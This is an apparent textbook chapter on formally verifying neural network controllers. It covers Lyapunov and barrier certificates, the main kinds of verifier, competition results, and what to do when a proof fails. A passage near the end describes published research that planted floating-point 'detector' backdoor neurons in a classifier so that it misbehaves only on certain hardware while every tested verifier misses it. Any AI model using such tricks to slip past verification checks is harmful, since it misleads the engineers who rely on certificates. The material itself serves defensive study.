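In the two-state example from the previous section, the next x₁ is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and the next x₂ is 0.5x₂. The function V = x₁² + 100x₂² is one of its Lyapunov functions. Suppose a verifier has proved that V falls by at least 60% per step from every state in the box B, where both variables lie in [−1, 1]. From (0, 1), V falls from 100 to 29, but the next state is (2, 0.5), which is outside B. The proof does not cover that state, so it does not rule out V rising afterwards.

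The older remedy keeps only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box B. V is at least 1 everywhere on the border of B, so this set is the ellipse V < 1, which fills 8% of B. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, object that the verifier still has to prove decrease on the whole box, although most of the box lies outside the certified set. With a neural V, the smaller set may also be unsafe, because a discrete step can jump over the border of B to a place where V is also small.

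Yang and colleagues instead check that every state x in B meets at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), and the next state lies in B

Let S be the set of states in B with V < ρ. A state in S does not satisfy V(x) ≥ ρ, so it must satisfy the other condition. Its next state is then also in B with V < ρ, and is therefore in S. So no run that starts in S leaves it, as the Lyapunov theorem requires.

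In the two-state example, ρ can be as high as 7.25. S is then the part of the ellipse V < 7.25 inside B, and it fills 26% of B, over three times as much as before. For the running example's defective controller with V = x², checking all of [−1, 1] returns "falsified" because V rises from starting states above 0.9999. With ρ = 0.9997 and κ = 0.6, the new condition holds on the whole interval.

Whether a proof is possible can depend on this formulation. For a six-state quadrotor, Yang and colleagues found that a gradient search always turned up violations of the whole-box condition during training. When they trained with the new condition, the search soon stopped finding violations.

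The set where V decreases can be much larger than S. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, it extends beyond every sublevel set inside the target region, which the paper cites as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the proven one. The true region may be larger, but this does not prove it, because a run that starts in the set where V decreases can leave that set.

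### Continuous time

For a plant in continuous time, Li and colleagues (2025) choose two levels, c₁ < c₂, and check two conditions:

- Wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂ in B, the rate of change of V is negative.
- Wherever V is at most c₂ on a face of B, the velocity points into B.

The condition on the faces is enough to keep runs inside the box, because a continuous run cannot leave without crossing a face. Every run that starts in B with V at most c₂ then reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This proof assumes continuous feedback rather than sample-and-hold. The discrete-time proof covers only the control instants.

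### Four kinds of checker

A checker tries to show that no state violates the condition. The four main kinds accept different functions and become slow for different reasons.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula that contains arithmetic. Here the formula describes a violation of the Lyapunov conditions. The solver dReal accepts almost any function used in engineering, including sines, exponentials and tanh. It uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of the box where the formula cannot hold, splits the rest and repeats. If nothing remains, the box contains no violation, and this answer is exact. Otherwise dReal returns a small box where the formula holds to within a tolerance δ, so the reported violation may be a false alarm. In the running example with V = x² and δ = 0.001, any state with |x| below 0.032 can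 trigger a false alarm, because V falls by less than 0.001 there.

Interval arithmetic doesn't track the dependencies between the controller, the plant and the Lyapunov function V, so dReal may need to split the region into a huge number of tiny boxes. According to Yang and colleagues, this is why SMT-based work has produced only simple controllers.

Mixed-integer programming needs the controller, the plant and V to be piecewise linear, although some solvers also allow quadratic terms. A plant with curved dynamics needs a piecewise linear approximation with a bound on its error. The solver maximises V(next state) − (1 − κ) · V(x) over the box. If the maximum is zero or less, V decreases as required throughout the box. If it is positive, the solver returns the state with the largest violation. The running time depends largely on the number of unstable neurons, and those in V count twice because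 the program evaluates V at both the current and the next state. For a controller with 32 neurons and a V with 40, the program may need 112 binary variables.

Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomials, but it can work on the sublevel set without a box. It looks for a polynomial s(x), itself a sum of squares, such that

(1 − κ) · V(x) − V(next state) − s(x) · (ρ − V(x))

is also a sum of squares. Wherever V is below ρ, the last product is at least zero, so V must decrease as required. The size of the program is the main obstacle. If V has degree 4 and the plant's equations have degree 3, V(next state) has degree 12. The program then needs a matrix with 924 rows for six states and 18,564 rows for twelve. Yang and colleagues also note that the method cannot handle their simulated lidar, whose readings stop at a maximum distance.

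Branch and bound with linear bounds, as in α,β-CROWN, works as follows:

1. A gradient search looks for a violation and stops the process if it finds one.
2. The verifier computes linear bounds on V and on the other quantities in the condition, for many boxes at once.
3. It removes each box on which the bounds prove V ≥ ρ, or prove both the decrease and that the next state stays in B.
4. It splits every remaining box in two, usually along the side that contributes most to the linear bound, and returns to step 2.
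5. It reports "verified" when no boxes remain, and "unknown" if time runs out first.

This method works for any function made of operations with known linear bounds. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues list trigonometric functions, exponentials, division and all the common activations among these operations. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Splitting the region into boxes gets slower as the number of states grows. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes for two states and 4,096 for twelve. Continuous-time checks are also harder because they multiply the gradient of V by the velocity, and linear bounds on a product are loose. For the product xy over a box with sides w and h, the best linear bounds are off by as much as wh/4. A mixed-integer solver splits on neurons instead of states, so it may work better for a small network with many states.

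Finding the largest valid ρ normally takes a series of complete verification runs. Li and colleagues (2025) instead adjust c₁ and c₂ during a single run. When the search finds a violation, the verifier moves the nearer level just far enough to exclude it. The proofs for earlier boxes remain valid because each adjustment only weakens the claim.

### How the checkers compare

Li and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, write in their tutorial that SMT, mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods typically scale poorly. The main measurements supporting this claim come from papers that share authors with the tutorial.

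Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify four controllers that Wu and co-authors had trained in 2023 for their mixed-integer verifier. The mixed-integer verifier was faster on a pendulum (7.8 s against 11.3 s), where most of α,β-CROWN's time was spent starting up. α,β-CROWN was faster on a four-state cart-pole (129 s against 448 s) and on a six-state aircraft model called PVTOL (217 s against 1,935 s). The aircraft comparison covers less than Wu and co-authors intended, because a mistake in their code left out every state with any variable within 0.1 of zero, which is about 47% of the box.

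Li and colleagues (2025) compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on six two-state problems. They report that α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster, but their times for path tracking with the larger steering limit, 3.8 s for α,β-CROWN and 114 s for dReal, differ by a factor of only 30. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because dReal does not use a graphics processor.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), by researchers at other universities, gives a less optimistic assessment of branch and bound, describing both it and SMT checks as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. The paper proposes a competing method, so its assessment isn't neutral either.

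### The difficulty at the target

At the target, V is zero before and after the step, so the change in V is zero. Any error in the upper bound on this change makes the bound positive, and the proof fails.

In the running example with V = x², plain intervals bound the next state over [−δ, δ] by [−2.2δ, 2.2δ]. V is therefore at most 4.84δ² after the step and may be 0 before it, so the upper bound on the change in V is 4.84δ². This is positive for every δ, so splitting never produces a box around 0 on which the verifier can prove the decrease condition. Even with the exact range of the next state, [−0.2δ, 0.2δ], the upper bound would be 0.04δ² if the verifier bounded V before and after the step separately.

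Away from 0 the proof works. On a box [a, b] with a > 0, intervals bound the next state by 1.2b − a, so V falls if

1.2b − a < a, that is, if b < (5/3)a.

Fourteen boxes on each side of 0 therefore cover everything from 1 down to 0.001. A verifier that can only halve boxes needs 20 on each side. Each further factor of ten takes four or five more well-chosen boxes, and no finite number of boxes reaches 0. With several state variables, each of these boxes is replaced by a shell around the target, and filling each shell takes many boxes.

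Whether the proof includes 0 can depend on the form of V. If the verifier splits the running example at 0, the loop is exactly 0.2x on each side. With V = |x|, the change on [0, δ] is −0.8x, which a linear bound matches exactly, so the proof includes 0. With V = x², the change is curved and the problem remains. Yang and colleagues adjusted their splitting rule to favour cuts at the target, where the bounds have to be tightest.

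A sum-of-squares proof does not have this difficulty. In the running example, V(x) − V(next state) = 0.96x², which is a square, so the inequality holds for every x, including 0.

Many proofs exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. If this neighbourhood is a box, a trajectory may enter it and leave again. Li and colleagues (2025) instead exclude the sublevel set V ≤ c₁, which no trajectory leaves after entering.

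They report that the excluded sets take up less than 0.1% of the certified region's volume, but a set with so little volume can still be wide enough to matter. For the cart-pole, the share is 0.003%. Because the cart-pole has four state dimensions, an excluded set with the same shape as the full region would be about 7% as wide. An engineer who needs the cart to stop accurately needs to know the width of the excluded set.

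**Allowing a tolerance.** A simple example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses the condition V(next state) − (1 − κ) · V(x) < 0.000001, with κ = 0.1. In the running example, intervals can prove this on [−0.00045, 0.00045], so the verifier finishes. But the condition allows V to rise slightly near the target, so it guarantees only that V eventually settles at or below 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, or |x| at or below about 0.0032. The tutorial uses the same arithmetic for disturbances. If wind can add at most ν to V at each step and ν/κ ≤ ρ, no run that starts in the sublevel set V ≤ ρ leaves it.

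Close to the target, a proof can use the loop's linear approximation instead of checking the Lyapunov conditions. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses both kinds of proof for a controller that levitates an iron ball. dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions away from the target. Near the target, the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the linearised loop was −7.48. Because this is negative, runs that start close enough to the target converge to it.

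Eigenvalues alone do not determine how near the target a run must start to converge. The linear argument must cover the whole excluded set, which requires a bound on the nonlinear part. Suppose the next state is 0.2x plus an error of at most 10x². The next state's size is then at most (0.2 + 10|x|) · |x|, which is smaller than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < 0.08. If the verifier has proved the Lyapunov conditions everywhere in the region outside [−0.001, 0.001], the two proofs overlap and together establish convergence to 0. This argument may not apply to a ReLU controller with a corner at the target.

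### Lyapunov barrier certificates

If a controller settles slightly off target, as those from reinforcement learning often do, an engineer may only need it to reach a goal set without passing through an unsafe one. A Lyapunov barrier certificate proves this with a function V and a level c that meet three conditions:

- V is at most c at every start.
- V is above c at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal with V at most c, V falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step.

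A run then reaches the goal within (c − m)/ε steps, where m is the smallest value of V, and can't reach an unsafe state first. For the running example, take V = |x|, c = 1 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.01. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.008 per step, so every run arrives within 125 steps. Three steps are actually enough, but the bound is loose because it applies the smallest decrease to every step.

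The verifier does not have to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases inside the goal, which avoids the difficulty at the target. But the certificate does not cover what happens after the system reaches the goal, and the controller could drive it straight out again. Showing that the system stays requires a further proof that, after reaching the goal, no run leaves it or some slightly larger safe set.

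If only safety matters, a barrier function is enough. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a continuous-time version, in which a function h is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and its rate of change there is at least −αh for some positive α. So h can fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and no run crosses into the unsafe set. These conditions are again inequalities over a box, so the same verifiers can check them.

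### What researchers have certified

In their work on neural Lyapunov control, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used an SMT solver both to find counterexamples and to check the result. According to Yang and colleagues, this method did not work well beyond two states. Li and colleagues (2025) found that the 2019 paper's published code for its path-following example forces the command to zero at the target, where the vehicle needs a nonzero command. The target is therefore not an equilibrium of the closed loop, and the guarantee for that example does not hold. Dai and co-authors (2021) instead used mixed-integer programming, which handled more states but required piecewise linear plants.

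Yang and colleagues then used branch and bound, with a single formal check after training. The table lists the discrete-time systems they certified. An observer is a network that estimates the full state from partial measurements. Including its estimation errors in the state doubles the number of state variables.

| System | States | Controller neurons | Observer neurons | V | Verification time |
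|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | – | network, 40 neurons | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 32 | – | network, 40 neurons | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle measured only | 4 | 24 | 16 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 | – | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 16 | 16 | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

These networks are very small, and the Lyapunov function V is quadratic for the harder systems. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also uses a quadratic V for most of its systems. The certified regions can be small too. For the quadrotor with lidar, the box allows height errors of at most 0.1 and tilts of at most 36 degrees.

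Li and colleagues (2025) use two-stage training with Zubov sampling on continuous-time systems, aiming for much larger regions. Volumes in the next table are comparable only between methods for the same system, because each system has its own state variables.

| System | States | α,β-CROWN | dReal | Volume of region | Evidence for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s | 58 | proof |
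| Double integrator | 2 | 3.0 s | 359 s | 303 | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s | 2,947 | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s | 1,169 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 21 hours | no answer | 306 | proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 58 hours, thin band only | – | 6.6 million | gradient search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | simulated runs |

"Proof" here means a proof that every run reaches the small excluded set around the target. For the cart-pole, the new region is about 330 times as large as the best one from an earlier method, which had a volume of 0.93 and was reached in only one of five attempts.

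Verification took about 4 s for the two-state system and 21 hours for the four-state cart-pole, ten times as long as training the cart-pole's controller and V. The larger region probably accounts for some of the increase, since Yang and colleagues verified a cart-pole in 129 s using a discrete-time model and a far smaller certified region.

For the planar quadrotor, the 58-hour computation proved only that V decreases where it lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. A run that starts with V below 0.2 never leaves that region, because V would have to increase through this band. The proof does not show that the run converges. Evidence for convergence over the larger region comes from a gradient search that found no violations.

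For the twelve-state quadrotor, longer searches often found states where V did not decrease, so this V is not a valid Lyapunov function on the region. But more than a million simulated runs from the region all converged. By the zero-failure formula, the failure rate for runs drawn the same way is below about 5 in a million, at 99% confidence. The controller may well be stable, but the evidence is statistical rather than a proof.

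Most work from 2026 aims to make such proofs faster or more exact. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that certified training produced a planar quadrotor controller that could be verified in a fifth of the time. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers describe Clip-and-Verify, a new technique that uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. The developers say it reduces the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by over 50%.

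Ledesma Martin and Pauli still use mixed-integer programming, with quadratic terms where V requires them, and enlarge the certified region iteratively. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, return to exact enumeration. Their V is a ReLU network, so it is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces. Their program lists these pieces in parallel and applies to each a test that is sound and complete for the plant's original smooth equations, so it avoids the approximation that mixed-integer methods need.

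Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying a piecewise affine neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a candidate fails, but unless NP = co-NP, some valid candidates have no short proof of validity. Like the hardness results for reachability, this result concerns only the worst case.

The neural network verification competition now includes Lyapunov problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which tools must prove that the Lyapunov function V decreases on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V < c₂ for a planar quadrotor. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which replaces the quadrotor's equations with a shallow ReLU network so that tools without support for sines can take part. A "verified" result therefore applies only to the network approximation, on the ring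 tested.

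## What to do when the verifier answers "unknown"

A verifier answers "unknown" either because some initial state violates the claim, so no sound method could prove it, or because the claim is true but the enclosure is too loose to show it. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) gives the same two reasons for a failed proof. A violation requires a new controller or a weaker claim, while a loose enclosure requires more computation or a different tool. It makes sense to search for violations first, because the search often takes seconds and tightening an enclosure can take hours.

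### Searching for a violation

The simplest way to search for a violation is to simulate the loop from random starts. The defective controller from the section on testing violates its claim only from starts above 0.9999, so a random search needs 20,000 runs on average to find one.

A gradient-guided search needs far fewer runs. It scores each run higher the closer it came to a violation, moves the starting state in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. If a move takes the starting state outside the initial set, the search returns it to the nearest point inside. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure to find worst-case inputs while training a controller.

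Suppose the score for the defective loop is |x| after one step. From nearly every positive start, the next state is 0.2x, so the score rises with x and the search moves up to x = 1, where the next state is 1.8. From a negative start, the search moves down to −1 and gets stuck at a score of 0.2. About half of searches therefore find the violation. This search would also usually miss a narrow spike inside the initial set, such as the one at x = 0.3 that adaptive sampling missed.

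Trying the corners of the initial set can also reveal a violation, as it did in the double pendulum benchmark of the 2026 ARCH competition. Two linked rods stand on end, and a network sets the torque at each joint. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3. With the controller named "more robust", all four must stay within [−1.5, 1.5] for 0.4 s, or 20 control periods. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach found a violation by starting all four variables at 1.3. JuliaReach started from the same corner and found one within 18 control periods, using 0.4 s of computing time. In the airplane benchmark, starting every uncertain variable at its maximum also leads to a violation within seven control periods. Even with 12 uncertain variables, the 4,096 corners are few enough to simulate, but a violation may start from a point in the interior instead.

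The other double pendulum controller, named "less robust", satisfies its claim. Its limits are wider, from −1.7 to 2, although they apply for a full second. The two controllers are checked against different claims, so their names are no guide to the verdicts.

### Confirming the violating run

A simulated violation may be a numerical error, so the next step is to recompute the run with sets. The tool encloses the motion as usual, but starts from the single initial state that led to the violation instead of the whole initial set. Because a single state has no width, the enclosure normally stays narrow and the computation is short. CORA's entire falsification of the double pendulum took 5.6 s.

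Proving safety requires the enclosure to avoid the unsafe set at every moment, while proving a violation requires the whole enclosure to lie inside the unsafe set at some moment. If the limit is 1 and the enclosure at some step is [1.79, 1.81], the run violates the claim. If the enclosure is [0.999, 1.003], the run may or may not violate it. An engineer should treat a result this close to the limit as a failure anyway, since few plant models are accurate to a fraction of a percent.

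The violation must also occur in the control loop that the claim describes. In the single pendulum benchmark, immrax found that a run from the upper corner of the initial set misses its deadline, while the other three tools verified the claim. Immrax models the feedback as continuous, so its violation does not disprove the claim, which is about a sample-and-hold controller.

### When the search finds nothing

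Failing to find a violation does not prove that the controller is safe, but the simulated runs still help explain the "unknown". In the running example, no simulated run exceeds 0.2 after one step, while the limit is 1 and the interval bound is 2.2. Because the runs stay so far below the limit, a loose enclosure is a more likely cause than a real violation. If the worst simulated run comes within a percent or two of the limit, as in spacecraft docking, even a slightly loose enclosure will cross the limit, and the search is also more likely to have missed a violation.

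Running a second tool can resolve an "unknown". CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" double pendulum after 5.6 s, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verified it, so CORA's enclosure was too loose. Unlike repeating a random test until it passes, trying several tools or settings does not weaken the result, because a sound proof is valid however many attempts failed before it.

### Splitting the initial set

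If the enclosure is too loose, the usual remedy is to split the initial set and verify each piece separately. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds because each variable has a smaller range and fewer neurons are unstable.

In the running example, intervals bound |x| after one step by 2.2. Splitting [−1, 1] at 0 lowers the bound to 1.2, since on [0, 1] the plant's term 1.2x is at most 1.2 and the command is at most 0. Four equal pieces give 0.7, which is enough to prove that |x| stays at most 1, and twenty pieces give 0.3. With an even number n of equal pieces, the bound is 0.2 + 2/n, so halving the gap between the bound and the true value of 0.2 takes twice as many pieces.

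With zonotopes, the single cut at 0 is enough. Both neurons are stable on each side of it, so the bound is exactly 0.2. A better enclosure or a well-placed cut can therefore avoid much of the splitting.

The savings matter because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables that need cutting. Twenty pieces per dimension make 160,000 pieces in four dimensions and about 4 × 10¹⁵ in twelve. Even four pieces per dimension make almost 17 million in twelve dimensions. In practice, developers cut only some of the variables, some more finely than others. The following results from the 2026 competition show how much computation this takes.

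| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but six start at exactly zero, so at most six need their ranges split. CROWN-Reach split the three position coordinates into eight parts each and one velocity into two. It processed the pieces in parallel and still needed almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. On the double pendulum, CORA fails but CROWN-Reach succeeds. CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach but finished in a twelfth of the time. The number of pieces therefore predicts running time poorly, because running time also depends on how long each piece takes and how many the tool can process at once.

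JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only when its developers shrank the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundredfold, from [−0.4, 0.4] to [−0.004, 0.004]. Covering the full set would take a trillion boxes of that size. The small set took about 10 s to verify, so at that rate, checking the boxes one after another would take about 300,000 years.

Splitting also helps to find violations. If a tool divides the defective controller's initial set into 20 pieces, interval bounds prove that the next state stays within the limit for all of them except [0.9, 1]. Halving that piece nine times, each time discarding the half that passes, leaves a piece about 0.0002 wide, in which half of random starts violate the claim. The search for violations is therefore worth repeating inside the pieces that remain unproven.

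Splitting can fail when the plant is complicated, even if the controller is tiny. Kessler and colleagues studied a palm-sized glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Its controller has 11 hidden neurons, but its aerodynamic equations contain many more nonlinear terms than any ARCH benchmark. CORA could not handle the full equations. With simplified equations, the reachable set still exploded after relatively few time steps until the researchers split the range of starting heights and cut the time step to 0.01 s. Some of the computations then took over eight hours. The researchers varied only the starting height, because the set exploded again when they allowed a range in several variables.

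### Changing the controller

Two controllers can behave identically and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. In the running example, the network

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1)

also computes u = −x on [−1, 1]. Its one neuron is never off there, so a zonotope gives the exact next state, [−0.2, 0.2], without any splitting. The original network, with its two unstable neurons, gives [−0.7, 0.7]. The replacement is worse outside the initial set, because its command cannot exceed 1. From any start below −5, the state now runs away.

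Chaudhury and colleagues train controllers to be easier to verify. At each training iteration, they use CROWN's linear bounds to compute enclosures of the reachable states over the whole horizon. They penalize the enclosures' volume, distance from the goal and overlap with obstacles. For a simple vehicle model, they trained one controller with a weight of 4 on the volume and another with a weight of 0.05. The two controllers behaved almost the same in simulation, but the first one's enclosures were much tighter. The penalties only encourage safe behaviour, so the finished controller still needs a safety proof. It is also tailored to one initial set and one arrangement of obstacles.

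Set-based training, introduced for supervised learning in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), updates the weights using whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers that learn by trial and error. A training step works as follows:

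1. The algorithm surrounds the observed state with a small box that represents measurement error.
2. It pushes the box through the controller as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible commands.
3. It computes how the centre of this set should move to earn more reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. It adds a penalty on the logarithm of the set's width and computes how each generator should change to reduce it.
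5. It passes both results back through the layers and adjusts the weights.

In the running example, the command's zonotope is −e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. The penalty pulls all three coefficients towards zero at the same rate. The last two are the errors from the unstable neurons, and shrinking them makes the controller easier to verify. But the first is the controller's response to the state, so the penalty also weakens the feedback. If it reduced the command from −x to −0.5x, the loop would keep 70% of the state at each step instead of 20%. At −0.2x, the loop would no longer converge.

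This is probably why set-trained controllers tend to be cautious. Wendl and colleagues trained controllers for a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and report that the most robust one flies more slowly and reaches its goal later. Set-trained controllers can do worse than ordinary ones when there is little or no measurement error. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between performance and robustness.

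The ARCH competition's navigation benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle on the way to its goal, compares the two kinds of training directly. It includes two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and only one had set-based training.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | verified, 22 s, 25 pieces |
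| JuliaReach | could not verify | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | verified, 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller because it no longer had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was six times faster. CORA's developers also devised the training method, so the other tools' results are more independent evidence that it works. Those results suggest a real benefit, but they come from a single pair of controllers, and the competition compares how long the controllers take to verify rather than how well they drive.

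Set-based training also takes longer. For a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues measured 4.4 s per ten training rounds, against 2.4 s for standard training. The time rose to 12.4 s when they also pushed sets through the critic, the second network that estimates future reward. Set-based training let them verify controllers under measurement errors up to nine times as large. For a simulated hopping robot, whose dynamics current verification tools do not support, they could show only that the controller withstood simulated attacks.

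Training against individual worst-case inputs is a simpler alternative, but the evidence for it is mixed. Wendl and colleagues found that it protected controllers against the attack used in training but did not improve the performance they could prove. Kessler and colleagues saw a modest gain. At one strict setting, the share of training points around which they could prove the glider's controller robust rose from 17.0% to 23.9%. They could also prove that the glider ended near its target line with the controller trained this way, but not with the original. They caution that the two controllers may also differ in how accurately they learned the task.

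Two recent methods train the controller together with a certificate, as in the search for Lyapunov functions:

- *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains both on worst cases found by gradient search, tries to make the certified region as large as possible, and then checks the result with α,β-CROWN.
- *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* trains a controller and a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which any two runs approach each other. It computes guaranteed bounds during training instead of relying on exact checks afterwards.

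*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies set-based training to the certificate itself, training and verifying a neural barrier function at the same time.

Training with reachable sets does not always lead to a proof. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the target and compute, for each time step, a zonotope of states from which some permitted command leads into the next zonotope. They then train a network to steer through these sets. The sets guarantee that a suitable command exists, but not that the network chooses it, so Xu and colleagues finish with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee.

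### Changing the claim

The remaining option is to prove a weaker claim, most often by shrinking the initial set, which can make the certificate nearly useless.

In the running example, the interval bound on |x| grows by a factor of 2.2 at each step, so intervals can prove the 10-step claim if the loop starts within 0.00037 of zero. That proof is sound but gives almost no information about the controller. The same claim holds with no controller at all, and even with the signs in the network swapped, which makes the state itself grow by a factor of 2.2 per step. For any weakened claim, it is useful to check whether a bad controller, or none, would also satisfy it.

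The small set of initial states that JuliaReach uses for the quadrotor passes this check. The quadrotor starts near altitude 0 and must reach and stay in a band around 1, which requires a working controller. The proof therefore shows that the controller can make the climb from an almost perfect start, but not that it can handle gusts or a less precise launch.

A smaller initial set is no drawback if the system always starts inside it. For example, a clamp might hold a drone level until release. The engineer then has to show that the clamp is accurate enough, and the certificate should state this as a condition. No clamp could meet this condition for the glider, because five of its six starting values are exact numbers and a real launch would practically never match them.

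Loosening the limits has a similar effect. Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that the glider's controller always pitches down when the glider is too far above its target line, but they succeeded only for distances above 46, or above 30 after adversarial training. The horizontal positions in the training data span only about 41, and the researchers consider guarantees this loose useless in practice.

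When an enclosure grows too large only late in the horizon, a shorter horizon may give a claim that is already proved, but it can also miss failures that develop slowly. For example, a car that ignores the one ahead would satisfy the cruise control claim, because that claim covers only 5 s. A short horizon is enough only if something else takes over when it ends, such as a backup controller whose own certificate covers every state in the last enclosure.

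Training can sometimes remove the need for a time horizon. Chaudhury and colleagues added a training penalty on how much the enclosure changes from one step to the next, starting at step 22. After training, the enclosure at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, which proves that the vehicle stays in the step-22 enclosure from then on. That enclosure was about 5.5 long and 1 wide, while the goal region was 1 by 1, so this proves that the vehicle stays near its goal for unlimited time, but not that it stays in the goal.

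## How a proved certificate can still be wrong

A proof applies to the equations that model the system, and the program that produced it may have bugs. The controller that runs uses rounded numbers, may react late, and relies on imperfect sensors. Any of these can make a "verified" control loop fail.

### Rounding

Verifiers treat a network's sums as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them to a limited number of digits. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format has no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Double precision gives 1. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

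The one-neuron network from the previous section, u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1), shows how rounding can invalidate a stability proof. In exact arithmetic it computes u = −x on [−1, 1], so every run from there converges to 0. In single precision, x + 1 rounds to exactly 1 once x is within about 0.00000003 of zero. The command is then 0, and the state grows by 20% per step until x + 1 no longer rounds to 1. The state keeps moving within about 0.000000075 of zero instead of converging. The original two-neuron network doesn't have this problem, because it never adds a large number to a small one.

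An error of that size would concern few engineers, and the safety claim still holds because its margin of 0.8 is much larger than the error. Rounding is mainly a problem for proofs with almost no margin, such as exact reachable sets that just touch a limit and Lyapunov conditions close to the target. A loose enclosure usually has enough extra width to cover the rounding error.

Careful verifiers round their bounds outward to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this guarantees the bounds only for the network computed with exact real numbers. They call a verifier practically sound if its bounds also contain every output the deployed network can produce, and they know of no verifier that achieves this in general.

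Attacks on this gap date back to at least 2021, when Jia and Rinard searched for inputs at the edge of what a verifier had proved, where rounding alone changes the network's answer. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Another 2021 attack, by Zombori and co-authors, exploits numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver, so it fails against verifiers that only propagate bounds.

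Szász and colleagues planted detector neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One detector computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ or 2⁵³ depending on the precision to be detected. Its output shows which precision the computer uses, and the rest of the network gives wrong answers in one of the two cases. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. A second type of detector responds to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once. On the same graphics processor, one such network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time.

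The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Added from left to right, the terms sum to 512. If ω comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues ran on these networks missed both this backdoor and the one based on precision. None of the eight environments in which they ran the networks triggered the hardest detector, but another environment might.

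These networks are deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like them. The risk matters most when the network comes from a supplier the certifier has no reason to trust. A few test runs on the final hardware and software would reveal the precision backdoor at once, but tests on a developer's workstation might not.

Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the computer always adds in the same known order and the bounds use the same order, precision and rounding rules. Parallel hardware often has no fixed order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound, as a possible alternative.

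### Wrong verdicts

VNN-COMP, the competition for tools that check networks in isolation, awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A tool therefore gains points on average by guessing if it is right more than 15 times in 16, but no certifier could accept an error rate close to 1 in 16. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

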